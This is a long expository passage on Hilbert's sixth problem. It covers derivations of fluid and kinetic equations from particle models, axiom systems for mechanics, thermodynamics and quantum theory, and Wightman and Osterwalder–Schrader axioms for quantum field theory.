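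where C is a constant. If h starts near zero, it can grow at most like e^(Ct) times something vanishing, so it stays near zero up to any fixed time.

The proof needs the noise to show that the error vanishes. Without it, nobody can rule out steady states other than equilibrium, in which some hidden pattern among the velocities persists for ever. A steady state of the noisy system must look the same after neighbours exchange momentum, so its velocities must follow a bell curve. Newton's laws then force the positions into their equilibrium pattern too. *Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* (2026) still lists this theorem among the best results available and describes the derivation without noise as open in general. Olla, Varadhan and Yau also altered the relation between momentum and velocity so that no particle could move arbitrarily fast, and this change would have to be removed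 as well.

### Particles on a lattice and on a line

With more randomness, much more can be proved. In the exclusion process, particles sit on the points of a line, at most one to a point, and each tries at random moments to hop to a neighbouring point. It stays put if that point is occupied. Write η(x) = 1 if point x is occupied and 0 if it is empty. If hops to the left and right are equally likely, the net flow from x to x + 1 is proportional to

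η(x)(1 − η(x + 1)) − η(x + 1)(1 − η(x)) = η(x) − η(x + 1)

The products cancel, so the average density obeys a simple equation of its own, which becomes the heat equation when seen from far away. If hops to the right are more likely, a product of two neighbouring η's remains, as in the first equation of the BBGKY hierarchy. Here one can replace its average by a product of densities, because the steady states of this process are known and the points in them are independent. The limit is

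∂ρ/∂t + c ∂(ρ(1 − ρ))/∂x = 0

where c measures the preference for the right. Its solutions form shocks, like the tail of a traffic jam, and Fraydoun Rezakhanlou proved in 1991 that the particles follow the correct solution even after a shock has formed. No derivation from Newton's laws in three dimensions does this.

Jeremy Quastel and Yau went further in 1998 with particles that have velocities and hop and collide at random on a three-dimensional lattice. They showed that in the limit the momentum of these particles follows Leray-type weak solutions of the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations for all time. Their derivation therefore holds even if a solution blows up, although a blow-up may leave open which weak solution the particles follow. A derivation from Newton's laws would have to remove the randomness, because these particles do not obey those laws either between collisions or during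 them.

A few systems need no added randomness. In the Lorentz gas, particles bounce off fixed obstacles but not off one another. Leonid Bunimovich and Yakov Sinai proved in 1981 that the particles spread out by diffusion when the obstacles are round and regularly spaced. But the obstacles absorb momentum, so the model does not produce fluid flow.

Hard rods on a line, which Carlo Boldrighini, Roland Dobrushin and Yuri Suhov treated in 1983, do flow. Rods of equal mass swap velocities when they collide. One can therefore follow a velocity instead of a rod, and see it jump ahead by one rod length ℓ at each collision with a slower rod. If the rods have density ρ and mean velocity u, a velocity v travels on average at

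(v − ℓρu) / (1 − ℓρ)

Hard rods of length ℓ at density ρ and temperature T have equilibrium pressure ρT/(1 − ℓρ), which is twice the ideal value when the rods fill half the line. So a rigorous theorem without dilution is possible. However, colliding rods only swap velocities, so the number of rods with each velocity never changes and the velocities do not settle into a bell curve. The limit is an equation for the density at every velocity, instead of Euler's equations for three quantities. Hard rods therefore have the kind of hidden steady states that Olla, Varadhan and Yau had to exclude.

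*Hydrodynamic limit of the Toda lattice* (2026) proves a similar limit for a chain of particles in which neighbours interact through a force that varies exponentially with distance. Benjamin Doyon and Herbert Spohn had predicted this limit. A shift that depends on the logarithm of the difference between two speeds replaces the fixed length ℓ. Systems like these are special because they have infinitely many conserved quantities, while an ordinary fluid has only a few.

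Another way to reach high density on a line is to drop the assumption that collisions are elastic. In *Microscopic derivation of the one-dimensional constrained Euler equations*, Perrin (2026) considers N solid particles that stick together when they meet. Packed end to end, they would fill exactly one unit of length. As N grows, the particles follow Euler's equations with a maximum density and a pressure that acts only where the material is fully packed. This model may suit crowds or grains better than molecules, which do not lose energy when they collide.

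### Long-range forces

In a plasma, a gas of charged particles, every particle acts on every other across large distances. If each of N particles exerts a force of size about 1/N, the total force on one particle stays finite, and for large N it is close to the average force F of the whole cloud. The density then obeys the Vlasov equation,

∂f/∂t + v·∇f + F·∇ᵥf = 0

where ∇ᵥ is the slope with respect to velocity. For smooth forces mathematicians proved this limit in the 1970s. The electric force is harder because it becomes infinite at zero distance. *Propagation of chaos with singular potentials* (2026) studies such singular forces, but gives its particles random kicks in addition to Newton's forces, and those would have to go.

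The Vlasov equation is reversible and has no collisions, so it does not bring a plasma to equilibrium. Small differences between the actual force and the average force drive the plasma there. Each particle receives about N random pushes of size 1/N in a unit of time. The squares of these pushes add up to N × 1/N² = 1/N, so their effect becomes noticeable only after a time of about N. Lev Landau found the equation for this slow process in 1936. It describes velocities that change gradually through diffusion and friction.

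One can obtain Landau's equation from Boltzmann's by assuming that every collision deflects the particles only slightly. But *Propagation of chaos for the Landau equation via microcanonical binary collisions* (2025) points out that this derives one equation for densities from another and does not start from particles. Feng and Wang (2025), in *Kac's Program for the Landau Equation*, start from N particles and cover the electric force. Their particles come from a model by Mark Kac and have velocities but no positions, and random collisions between them preserve momentum and energy. The gas is therefore the same everywhere, and which particles collide is determined by chance rather than by Newton's laws.

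Results closer to Newton's laws follow a single marked particle through a background in equilibrium, as the linear Boltzmann equation does. *Linear Landau equation as a limit of a tagged particle* (2026) proves that such a particle diffuses as the linear form of Landau's equation predicts, but in its model the background particles do not act on one another. It also states that there is no mathematical result for a dense gas in which all the particles interact weakly with one another. In *Lenard-Balescu thermalization*, Duerinckx and Le Bihan (2025) let the background particles interact and follow the marked one for a time of about N, but they truncate the BBGKY hierarchy and need a space of sufficiently many dimensions. A full derivation would have to use the full hierarchy, work in three dimensions and not assume a background in equilibrium.

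### Quantum particles

Whether quantum mechanics matters for a gas depends on the wavelength it assigns to each molecule. For nitrogen at room temperature, this is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, a twentieth of the molecule's diameter, so treating the molecules as Newtonian particles is a fair approximation. For liquid helium at 4 degrees above absolute zero, the wavelength is larger than the distance between neighbouring atoms, and the approximation fails.

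Lothar Nordheim wrote down a quantum version of Boltzmann's equation in 1928. For fermions, such as electrons, no two of which can occupy the same state, let W be the chance that a state is occupied. The bracket for collisions becomes

W(v′)W(v₁′)(1 − W(v))(1 − W(v₁)) − W(v)W(v₁)(1 − W(v′))(1 − W(v₁′))

The new factors express that a particle can enter a state only if that state is empty.

Madsen, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *On the asymptotic behavior at the kinetic time*, give what they describe as the first proof that the quantum kinetic limit is valid. Their fermions live on a lattice and interact weakly, with strength λ, so collisions take effect after a time of about 1/λ². The theorem shows that, for a system starting in equilibrium, the memory of a particle's momentum fades at the collision rate predicted by Nordheim's equation. Like Lanford, they expand the motion into a series,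 but theirs does not converge, so they cut it off after about |log λ| terms and bound the rest.

The result requires at least four dimensions and holds only for times up to a small multiple of 1/λ². It also assumes that equilibrium correlations between distant sites are weak. The paper says it covers "only a tiny piece of a much larger picture".

Mathematicians have made more progress on the quantum counterpart of the Vlasov equation, the Hartree equation, in which each particle moves in the average field of the others. *Derivation of the time-dependent Hartree equations for strongly interacting dense fermionic systems* (2025) derives it for a kind of dense matter, without assuming that the forces weaken as the number of particles grows. But the Hartree equation leaves out the collisions that bring a gas to equilibrium. To get from quantum particles to the equations of an ordinary fluid,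 mathematicians would still have to prove Nordheim's equation in three dimensions, away from equilibrium and for long times, and then take the hydrodynamic limit. The result would still apply only to weakly interacting matter, so it would not cover liquid helium.

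## Axioms for mechanics, thermodynamics, gravity and quantum mechanics

Deriving fluid equations from particle dynamics answers only part of Hilbert's sixth problem. On Corry's reading, Hilbert also wanted each physical theory to have its own axioms. Sauer (1998), in *The Relativity of Discovery*, quotes an 1894 lecture in which Hilbert told students to treat all other sciences on the model of geometry, starting with mechanics and then moving to optics and electricity. Some of the axiom systems that followed only organized known physics, while others led to new theorems or exposed an error.

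### Newton's mechanics as a definition

At Stanford in the early 1950s, J. C. C. McKinsey, A. C. Sugar and Patrick Suppes wrote axioms for Newton's mechanics. McKinsey and Suppes (1953), in *Philosophy and the Axiomatic Foundations of Physics*, define a system of classical particle mechanics as any five things of the following kinds:

- a finite, non-empty set P, whose members are the particles;
- an interval T of real numbers, the times;
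- a function m that gives each particle a positive number, its mass;
- a function s that gives each particle a position at each time;
- a function f that gives, for each particle p, time t and whole number i, the i-th force on p at t.

The forces on a particle must have a finite sum in whatever order one adds them, the position must have a second derivative, and

m(p) s″(p, t) = f(p, t, 1) + f(p, t, 2) + f(p, t, 3) + …

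This is Newton's second law, that mass times acceleration equals the total force. The axioms omit his third law, that forces come in equal and opposite pairs. Textbooks disagree about how to treat the third law, so McKinsey and Suppes asked whether every system that satisfies their axioms is part of a larger one that also satisfies it. Every such system is, because each particle at position s can be given a twin of the same mass at −s, with every force on the twin opposite to the matching force on the original. The twins obey the axioms, and all forces now come in pairs. A stricter form of the law also requires the two forces to act along the line between the particles. The motion of a few particles therefore can't refute the third law as long as they may have unseen partners.

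The axioms also determine which transformations preserve the laws of mechanics. If an observer moves at a constant velocity w, every position changes by −wt, whose second derivative is zero, so the equation still holds. McKinsey and Suppes report that, under a weak condition, only such Galilean transformations and changes of units always turn one system of particle mechanics into another. Their student Ernest Adams showed that every system of rigid bodies has a matching system of particles at fixed distances from one another. Hilbert had also wanted the laws of rigid bodies to be derived, but from a continuous material.

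Clifford Truesdell, who edited the journal to which they sent their axioms, complained that describing forces as triples of numbers that can be added together gave no deep insight into what forces are, as Suppes (1974) recalls in *The Axiomatic Method in the Empirical Sciences*. Suppes came to agree, but he denied that this made the axioms wrong. He thought the basic terms should be simpler, and pointed to David Krantz's work, which starts from arrangements of weights and strings that may or may not balance.

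The objection goes further than Suppes allowed. Any motion with a second derivative satisfies the axioms if one defines the force as mass times acceleration, just as any flow solves the Navier–Stokes equations with some force. Predictions come from laws for particular forces, such as gravity, and the axioms contain none. Hilbert's notes for a mechanics course in 1898–99 include a more informative result, which Joseph Bertrand had proved in 1873. If a force points towards a centre and depends only on the distance r from it, and every bounded orbit is closed, then the force is proportional to either 1/r² or r. This reasoning starts from the observed orbits and shows how few laws are compatible with them.

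### Entropy from an ordering of states

Thermodynamics deals with heat, work and temperature without mentioning molecules. Textbooks state its second law in several forms, for instance that no process can have as its only result the transfer of heat from a body to a hotter one. "Heat" and "hotter" have no definition at that point. In 1909 the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory instead based the law on the principle that every state of a system has other states arbitrarily close to it that the system cannot reach from it adiabatically, that is, without exchanging heat.

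Giulini (2022), in *Axiomatic Thinking in Physics*, explains how entropy follows. When a gas with energy U, pressure p and volume V changes slowly by a small amount, it absorbs the heat dU + p dV. The total heat absorbed between two states depends on the route, so a state does not contain any definite amount of heat. Carathéodory proved from his principle that one can divide by a function T of the state to get

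dS = (dU + p dV)/T

where S depends only on the state. T is the temperature, up to a choice of scale, and S is the entropy. For a dilute gas of N balls, U = (3/2)NT and pV = NT, so S = N log(V U^(3/2)) plus a constant.

With only two variables, such as U and V, a suitable T always exists. The principle matters for systems with three or more, such as two gases in thermal contact. A car cannot roll sideways, but a driver can get it into any nearby position by going back and forth while steering. The principle rules out combining adiabatic changes in this way to reach every nearby state, because then no entropy function could exist.

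Carathéodory's proof assumes that certain quantities vary smoothly, but they can jump when a substance melts or boils. *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Lieb and Yngvason, 1999) removes this assumption and starts from a relation between equilibrium states, without mentioning heat or temperature at first. X ≺ Y means that one can turn X into Y, even violently, using a device and a weight. The device must return to its initial state, so the only lasting change outside the system is the height of the weight. For example, let X and Y be the states of hydrogen in a cylinder before and after it expands explosively when the piston is released. Then X ≺ Y, but not Y ≺ X, because pushing the piston back leaves the gas with more energy than it had in X.

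In a later summary, Lieb and Yngvason, in *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, list six general axioms, where (X, Y) stands for two systems side by side:

- X ≺ X;
- if X ≺ Y and Y ≺ Z, then X ≺ Z;
- if X ≺ X′ and Y ≺ Y′, then (X, Y) ≺ (X′, Y′);
- if X ≺ Y, the same holds for any multiple of the amounts of matter;
- one can cut a system into parts and rejoin them without any lasting change;
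- if a change is possible with the help of arbitrarily small amounts of other matter, it is possible without them.

They also need the comparison hypothesis, that of any two states of the same matter at least one is accessible from the other. Now choose two reference states with X₀ ≺ X₁ but not X₁ ≺ X₀. The entropy S(X) is the largest fraction λ for which

((1 − λ)X₀, λX₁) ≺ X

For a worked example, let X₀ be a kilogram of water at 0 °C, X₁ a kilogram at 100 °C and X a kilogram at 50 °C, and ignore changes in volume and in heat capacity. Half a kilogram of each reference state gives X by simple contact, so λ is at least 0.5. With more hot water, contact alone would end above 50 °C, but an engine running between the hot and cold parts can take out the surplus energy and lift the weight. How much it can take out is limited. According to ordinary thermodynamics, the largest possible fraction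 is

λ = log(323.15/273.15) / log(373.15/273.15) = 0.539

where the temperatures are in kelvins. At this fraction, contact alone would give 53.9 °C, and the engine removes about 16 kilojoules. Somebody who had never heard of temperature could find 0.539 by trying different fractions and ever better engines.

These entropy values can then be used to predict the results of other experiments. A kilogram at 0 °C and a kilogram at 100 °C have a total entropy of 0 + 1 = 1. Two kilograms at 47 °C have a total of 1.018, so the first state can be changed into this one. Two kilograms at 45 °C have a total of only 0.978, so no device can produce that state from the first. Lieb and Yngvason find this additivity astonishing because it determines exactly which changes two systems can undergo together, whatever the details of their interaction.

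Lieb and Yngvason derive the comparison hypothesis, which earlier authors had assumed, from further axioms about energy, pressure and thermal contact, bringing the total to 15. Temperature appears only at the end, with 1/T as the rate at which S grows with energy. *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* attributes the large number of axioms partly to how much they yield, including an entropy that is additive and essentially unique. Lieb and Yngvason reply that other derivations have as many assumptions but leave some unstated.

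Lieb and Yngvason's axioms apply to equilibrium states of matter that one can scale up and down, which excludes single atoms and stars. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) adds that in strongly correlated systems, Boltzmann's entropy may have the required properties only approximately. But the axioms define precisely what a derivation of thermodynamics from the behavior of molecules would have to prove. In 1999, they wrote that such a derivation had eluded the deepest thinkers. Lanford's theorem and its extensions supply part of it for dilute gases.

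### Hilbert's own attempt in 1915

Hilbert's *Foundations of Physics* of November 1915 was far more ambitious. He described the world by fourteen functions of place and time. Ten of them, which he took from Einstein, determine distances and durations and thereby describe gravity. The other four are the electromagnetic potentials q₁ to q₄, whose derivatives give the electric and magnetic fields. He started from two axioms:

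- There is a "world function" H, built from these fourteen functions and their derivatives, and the actual fields are those for which small changes leave the integral of H over space and time unchanged to first order.
- H has the same value in all systems of coordinates.

The condition in the first axiom gives one equation for each function, fourteen in all. Hilbert took H to be K + L, where K is the curvature of spacetime and L contains the electromagnetic part. He deduced from the freedom to choose coordinates that L can depend on the derivatives of the potentials only through the electric and magnetic fields. This had been an assumption in earlier theories.

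The printer's proofs, dated 6 December, contain another axiom, which restricted the coordinates because Hilbert believed that conservation of energy required this. While revising the text, he found an expression for the energy that is conserved in all coordinates. This made the extra axiom superfluous, the kind of redundancy he had told mathematicians to look for, and he dropped it. According to Sauer, dropping it brought Hilbert into line with Einstein's final paper, but Hilbert also had mathematical reasons of his own.

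What Hilbert prized most was a unification. He saw that free choice of coordinates makes four of the fourteen equations redundant, and concluded that electromagnetism is an effect of gravity. Write the electromagnetic equations as E₁ = 0 to E₄ = 0, and let M be the table of electric and magnetic field components. Once the ten gravitational equations hold, Hilbert's result is that

Σₘ ( Mₘᵥ Eₘ + qᵥ ∂Eₘ/∂wₘ ) = 0  for v = 1, 2, 3, 4

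where w₁ to w₃ are the coordinates of space and w₄ is time. This is correct, but as the physicist John Stachel pointed out, it does not imply that the E's are zero. Suppose they are all zero at one moment. The identities then force only the time derivative of E₄ to be zero, so the other three may drift away.

If L contains the fields but not the potentials, the terms with qᵥ drop out. This leaves four linear equations for the four E's, and if M has an inverse, their only solution is zero. Felix Klein found in 1917 that this works for Maxwell's ordinary equations, which could therefore agree with Hilbert's claim. Even then, the electromagnetism comes from the choice of L, since a different L would give different equations that also follow from gravity.

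Hilbert also hoped to explain matter. The physicist Gustav Mie had proposed that electrons are just concentrated electromagnetic fields, and his theory required an L that contains the potentials. Mie's own choice of L failed because his electrons would attract one another and merge into a single lump. Hilbert put off the calculation to a later paper but never published it, though his colleague Erich Hecke asked him in March 1916, "When will you publish the electron?" Majer and Sauer, in *Hilbert's "World Equations" and His Vision of a Unified Science*, find him still defending his equations in 1923, when nobody had yet found an L with physically acceptable solutions. Hilbert said that Einstein had come back to them by "a colossal detour". Einstein had suggested in November 1915 that his own equations implied something about the nature of matter, but he withdrew this within two weeks.

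Hilbert's derivation of Einstein's equations from the curvature K remains valid, as does his theorem about redundant equations, which Emmy Noether generalized in 1918. Both depend only on how the equations relate to one another. The parts that failed were guesses about what matter is made of, which Hilbert had no way to check from his axioms.

### Von Neumann's postulates and one assumption too many

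Quantum mechanics arrived in 1925, and Hilbert soon worked on its axioms with his assistants John von Neumann and Lothar Nordheim. As Gorban quotes them, they wanted to state the physical requirements so clearly that "the mathematical model becomes uniquely determined". Von Neumann's book of 1932 gave the theory the form that physicists still use. In modern terms, its postulates are:

- The state of a system is a vector ψ of length 1 in a Hilbert space, a space with complex coordinates, possibly infinitely many, in which lengths and right angles make sense.
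- Each measurable quantity corresponds to a self-adjoint operator A, a linear map that stretches certain mutually perpendicular directions by real factors. These factors are the possible results.
- The probability of a result is the squared length of the part of ψ that lies in the corresponding directions. The average result is the inner product of ψ and Aψ.
- Between measurements, ψ changes by the Schrödinger equation, iħ dψ/dt = Hψ, where H is the operator for the energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.
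- After a measurement, only the part of ψ that belongs to the observed result remains, rescaled to length 1.

An electron's spin is the simplest case. Its Hilbert space has two dimensions, and one can picture its state as an arrow n of length 1 in ordinary space. Measuring the spin along a direction m with a magnet gives +1 or −1. If the angle between n and m is θ, the probability of +1 is (1 + cos θ)/2 and the average result is cos θ.

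Von Neumann asked whether the randomness might come from ignorance of further properties of each electron, called hidden variables, that fix every result in advance. He argued that this is impossible. In quantum mechanics, if C = A + B, the average of C is the average of A plus the average of B, and he assumed that the same holds for any collection of systems, including one in which all hidden variables are equal. In such a collection, every system gives the same result for a given measurement, so the average equals that result. If A and B are the spins along two perpendicular directions and C is the spin along the diagonal between them, the operators satisfy C = (A + B)/√2. Each result must be +1 or −1, but (±1 ± 1)/√2 is either 0 or ±√2, so the results cannot satisfy the same equation.

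The arithmetic is right, but physicists measure the diagonal spin in a separate experiment, with the magnet turned by 45 degrees, rather than by combining measurements of the other two. Nothing requires the individual results to add up, even though the averages, remarkably, do so in every quantum state. Grete Hermann, a mathematician and philosopher who had been Noether's student, published this objection in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found it independently and published it in 1966 with an explicit counterexample.

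In a simple version of the counterexample, each electron with arrow n also has a second arrow r of length 1, whose direction is chosen uniformly at random. The result along m is +1 if m makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with n + r, and −1 otherwise, so r fixes every result in advance. The component of r along m is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so the probability of +1 is (1 + cos θ)/2, as quantum mechanics requires. The model satisfies all the predictions for a single spin but violates von Neumann's rule for individual results, which proves by Hilbert's method that the rule is independent of those predictions.

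Some philosophers have defended von Neumann. Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that von Neumann meant to exclude only hidden variables that keep the quantum link between quantities and operators. That may be so, but for three decades most physicists cited the proof as if it excluded all hidden variables. David Bohm's 1952 theory, which has hidden variables and reproduces the usual predictions, should have been enough to make them suspicious.

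### Gleason's theorem

Andrew Gleason proved in 1957 how much one can get from a weaker assumption. Give every subspace of a Hilbert space a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for the whole space. Require the numbers to add up only when the subspaces are perpendicular, in which case a single experiment can distinguish them. If the space has at least three dimensions, every such assignment has the form

probability of P = trace(ρP)

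where P stands for the projection onto the subspace, ρ is an operator that represents a quantum state or a random mixture of states, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Von Neumann's rule for probabilities is therefore a theorem, given the Hilbert space and this mild form of additivity.

It follows that no assignment can consist only of zeros and ones, because trace(ρP) changes continuously as the subspace rotates. Two dimensions are an exception, as the model with the random arrow r shows. Bell saw that Gleason's theorem still assumes that a direction gets the same number in every set of perpendicular directions it belongs to, and in three dimensions it belongs to many. A hidden-variable theory can avoid the theorem if the result of a measurement also depends on what else the apparatus measures, as it does in Bohm's theory.

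### The Bell inequality

Bell found a more natural assumption in 1964, by considering two particles far apart. The following version comes from John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt (1969). Alice measures one particle in one of two ways, with result A or A′, and Bob measures the other with result B or B′. All results are +1 or −1. Suppose that one ordinary probability space, in Kolmogorov's sense, describes the particles, so that each outcome ω fixes all four numbers. Locality means that Alice's result does not depend on what Bob chooses to measure, and the reverse. Then for every ω,

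AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

One of B + B′ and B − B′ is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the whole expression is always 2 or −2, and its average lies between these values. If Alice and Bob choose their measurements independently of ω, they can estimate each of the four averages from separate runs.

Quantum mechanics allows pairs of electrons whose total spin is zero. If the two magnets are at an angle θ, the average product of the results is −cos θ. If Alice's directions are 0 and 90 degrees and Bob's are 45 and −45, three of the four combinations are 45 degrees apart, and A′ and B′ are 135 degrees apart. The sum is then −4/√2, about −2.83, outside the permitted range. Experiments have agreed with quantum mechanics since 1972. In 2015 a group in Delft measured 2.42 with electrons 1.3 kilometres apart, too far apart for a signal at the speed of light to connect the two measurements.

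This does not refute Kolmogorov's axioms, because each of the four experiments has its own ordinary probability space. Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that the four spaces can be combined into one exactly when all inequalities of this type hold. A single space is still possible if Alice's result can depend on Bob's distant choice, as in Bohm's theory, or if ω can influence what Alice and Bob decide to measure, which few physicists accept. Otherwise quantum mechanics needs its own calculus of probabilities. Gorban notes that Richard Feynman first presented this challenge to a large audience of probabilists in 1950, seventeen years after Kolmogorov's book.

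### Quantum theory from principles about information

Von Neumann and Gleason both started from a Hilbert space. In 2001 Lucien Hardy used five axioms about probabilities to derive that states are vectors with complex coordinates. He used two numbers for each kind of system. N is the largest number of states that a single measurement can tell apart with certainty, and K is the number of probabilities needed to specify a state, without assuming that they add up to 1. A coin has N = 2 and K = 2. An electron's spin also has N = 2, but K is 4, because specifying its state requires the averages along three perpendicular directions and the total probability.

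One of Hardy's axioms is that N and K both multiply when one combines two systems. Together with the other axioms, this implies that K is a power of N. K = N gives ordinary probability theory, and K = N² gives quantum theory. The multiplication axiom alone rules out a quantum theory with real instead of complex coordinates, because a single spin would then have K = 3, but a pair of spins would have K = 10 instead of 3 × 3 = 9.

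An axiom of continuity separates the coin from the spin. It requires that any state of maximal knowledge can be turned into any other reversibly and continuously, through further states of maximal knowledge. A spin satisfies this because it can turn gradually from up to down, while a coin has no states of maximal knowledge between heads and tails. The axiom therefore excludes K = N. To exclude N³ and higher powers, Hardy required K to be as small as the other axioms allow. This requirement looks more like a way to pick out the known answer than a fact about nature, and Lluís Masanes and Markus Müller managed without it in 2011.

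In the same year, Giulio Chiribella, Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Paolo Perinotti derived the theory from principles about processing information. Five of these also hold for ordinary probability, such as the principles that later choices do not affect the probabilities of earlier results and that one can identify the state of a pair by comparing measurements on its parts. Purification is the principle that singles out quantum theory. It says that any system whose state is incompletely known can be regarded as part of a larger system whose state is completely known, and in essentially only one way. This fails for coins, because anyone who knows the complete state of a pair of coins also knows the state of each. The two electrons with total spin zero are in a completely known state as a pair, yet each spin alone is as random as a fair coin.

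In 1953, McKinsey and Suppes rejected a postulate by the physicist Homi Bhabha because it used the word "information" without defining it. The new derivations avoid this problem because they define all their terms through probabilities of results. They explain the theory's form much better than von Neumann's list does, but they do not settle what happens in a measurement or whether hidden variables exist. They also leave out the forces, as the Stanford axioms for mechanics do, and cover only systems with a finite N, which excludes even the position of a single particle.

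## Axioms for quantum field theory and the search for theories that satisfy them

Von Neumann's postulates leave out special relativity. At high energies the number of particles can change, since an electron and its antiparticle can vanish into light, and light can turn back into particles. Physicists therefore start from fields, which extend over all of space and time, and treat particles as ripples in them. Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, recall that physicists already described electricity, magnetism and gravity by fields, and that a quantum theory of particles alone was "not the whole story". Quantum field theory extends quantum theory to fields and covers every known force except gravity. Physicists could calculate with it by the late 1940s, and axioms followed in the 1950s. OpenAI's models gave the first proof that a realistic interacting theory exists in four dimensions,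 three of space and one of time, in October 2026.

### A series without a sum

In quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, physicists write each prediction as a series in powers of about 1/137, a number that measures the strength of the electric charge. Many terms are infinite at first. To avoid this, physicists ignore effects below some tiny distance, adjust the electron's mass and charge to match their measured values, and then let the distance shrink to zero. Each term then tends to a finite number. For the strength of the electron's magnetism, the first correction is 0.00116, and the total through the fifth power agrees with experiment to about one part in a trillion.

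Freeman Dyson argued in 1952 that the full series has no sum. An ordinary integral has the same defect. Expanding

Z(λ) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ e^(−x²/2 − λx⁴) dx

in powers of λ gives 1 − 3λ + (105/2)λ² − (3465/2)λ³ + …. For λ = 0.01 the integral is about 0.974. The corrections shrink up to the seventh, which is about 0.0004, but then they grow, and the twentieth is larger than 3. The series has to fail, because if it converged for small positive λ it would also converge for small negative λ, where the integral is infinite. Dyson reasoned in the same way about a world in which like charges attract. Empty space would be unstable there, because particles could release unlimited energy by clumping together.

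A divergent series can be an excellent approximation, but it cannot serve as a definition. Z(λ) and Z(λ) + e^(−1/λ) have the same series, because every derivative of e^(−1/λ) tends to zero as λ does. At λ = 0.01 they differ by a negligible amount, about 10⁻⁴⁴, but for the strong force, which binds quarks into protons, the number corresponding to λ is not small. Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) reports an example from the physicist Nathaniel Craig, the mass of the proton. This mass comes mostly from the motion and interactions of the quarks and gluons inside, and the series is not useful for calculating it.

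Physicists compute such quantities by simulation, so the missing definition seldom troubled them. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the former physicist's blog 4 gravitons, explains that the lack of a definition would matter only in a controversy where somebody wanted a proof and had nothing exact to start from.

### Wightman's axioms

Arthur Wightman formulated axioms for quantum fields in the early 1950s and published them with Lars Gårding in 1964. For a single field without spin, in units in which light has speed 1, they are roughly:

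- The states are vectors in a Hilbert space. For every shift a in space and time and every rotation or change of velocity Λ, an operator U(a, Λ) turns each state into the shifted, rotated or moving one and leaves all probabilities unchanged.
- Energy and momentum satisfy E ≥ |p| in every state.
- There is exactly one state Ψ₀, the vacuum, that all these operators leave unchanged.
- For every smooth function h that vanishes outside a bounded region, there is an operator φ(h), the average of the field φ(x) weighted by h.
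- The field at one point becomes the field at another under a change of observer: U(a, Λ) φ(x) U(a, Λ)⁻¹ = φ(Λx + a).
- If no light signal can pass between x and y, then φ(x)φ(y) = φ(y)φ(x), so a measurement at one point cannot influence the other.
- By applying the field to the vacuum again and again and adding up the results, one can get arbitrarily close to any state.

The axioms use averages of the field over a region because its value at a single point has no meaning. A quantum field fluctuates even in empty space, and the fluctuations grow without bound as the region of measurement shrinks.

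One can describe a whole theory by its vacuum averages,

Wₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) = ⟨Ψ₀, φ(x₁) ⋯ φ(xₙ) Ψ₀⟩

Wightman proved that any list of functions with the right properties comes from exactly one theory that satisfies the axioms. Other theorems explain facts that physicists had found by experiment. Particles with half-integer spin, such as electrons, cannot share a state, while particles with whole-number spin can. Every particle must have an antiparticle of exactly the same mass. Wightman's axioms, like the Stanford axioms for mechanics, do not specify the forces, so these theorems hold whatever the forces are.

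### From quantum fields to random fields

Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader found another form of the axioms in 1973. In relativity, the squared separation of two events is |x|² − t². Replacing t by −iτ turns this into |x|² + τ², the square of an ordinary distance in four dimensions, and turns changes of velocity into rotations. The axiom that energy is never negative makes the replacement possible. A state of energy E changes in time by the factor e^(−iEt), which becomes e^(−Eτ) and therefore stays bounded for positive τ.

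After the change, the order of the fields no longer matters, and the vacuum averages can be averages over an ordinary random field. One then looks for a probability space in Kolmogorov's sense whose outcomes are entire fields on four-dimensional space. It must meet four conditions. The first three are that its averages don't grow too fast with the number of points, that shifting or rotating the space doesn't change the probabilities, and that what happens in regions very far apart is nearly independent. The fourth is reflection positivity. Let F be any quantity that depends only on the field at times τ > 0, and let θF be the same quantity for the field reflected to negative times. Then the average of (θF)*F must be zero or more, where * denotes the complex conjugate.

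This average becomes the squared length of a quantum state, which cannot be negative. It is easy to check for a field that depends on time alone and is Gaussian, meaning that its averages over pairs of times determine all the others. Suppose that φ(s)φ(t) has the average e^(−m|s−t|), with m > 0. For F = bφ(s) + cφ(t), with s and t positive, the average of θF times F is

b²e^(−2ms) + 2bc e^(−m(s+t)) + c²e^(−2mt) = (be^(−ms) + ce^(−mt))²

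which is never negative. The quantum system behind this field is an oscillator whose energy levels are m apart. With e^(−(s−t)²) instead, the probability space is just as good, but F = φ(½) − 6φ(1) gives about −0.24. This random field therefore corresponds to no quantum theory, and the example shows by Hilbert's method that reflection positivity does not follow from the other conditions.

Osterwalder and Schrader's first proof contained a mistake, which they corrected in 1975 by adding a limit on how fast the averages can grow. With that limit, a suitable random field always yields a theory that satisfies Wightman's axioms.

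### Axioms in search of an example

The free field, whose particles pass through one another without any effect, satisfies all these axioms. They are therefore consistent in Hilbert's sense, but physicists also needed examples in which particles interact. If the axioms had excluded collisions, the theorems about spin and antiparticles would have applied only to particles that never interact. Rudolf Haag gave some reason to worry about this in 1955, when he showed that an interacting field cannot act on the Hilbert space of the free field in the way that textbook calculations assume. There was no such difficulty with Kolmogorov's axioms, since coins and dice were interesting examples from the start.

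The simplest way to make a field interact is to add a term λφ⁴ to its energy. The random field should then have a probability density proportional to e^(−A), with

A(φ) = ∫ (½|∇φ|² + ½m²φ² + λφ⁴) dᵈx

where d is the number of dimensions, counting time. This formula has two defects. Infinitely many dimensions have no uniform volume with respect to which e^(−A) could be a density, and a typical field is so irregular that φ⁴ is infinite everywhere. One can replace space by a grid of points a distance a apart, inside a box, which leaves an ordinary integral over finitely many numbers. The task is to show that the averages converge to something with interaction as the grid becomes finer and the box larger.

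### Two and three dimensions

In two dimensions, the average c of φ² at a point of the free field grows like (1/2π) log(1/a) as the grid is refined. The remedy is to replace φ⁴ by

φ⁴ − 6cφ² + 3c² = (φ² − 3c)² − 6c²

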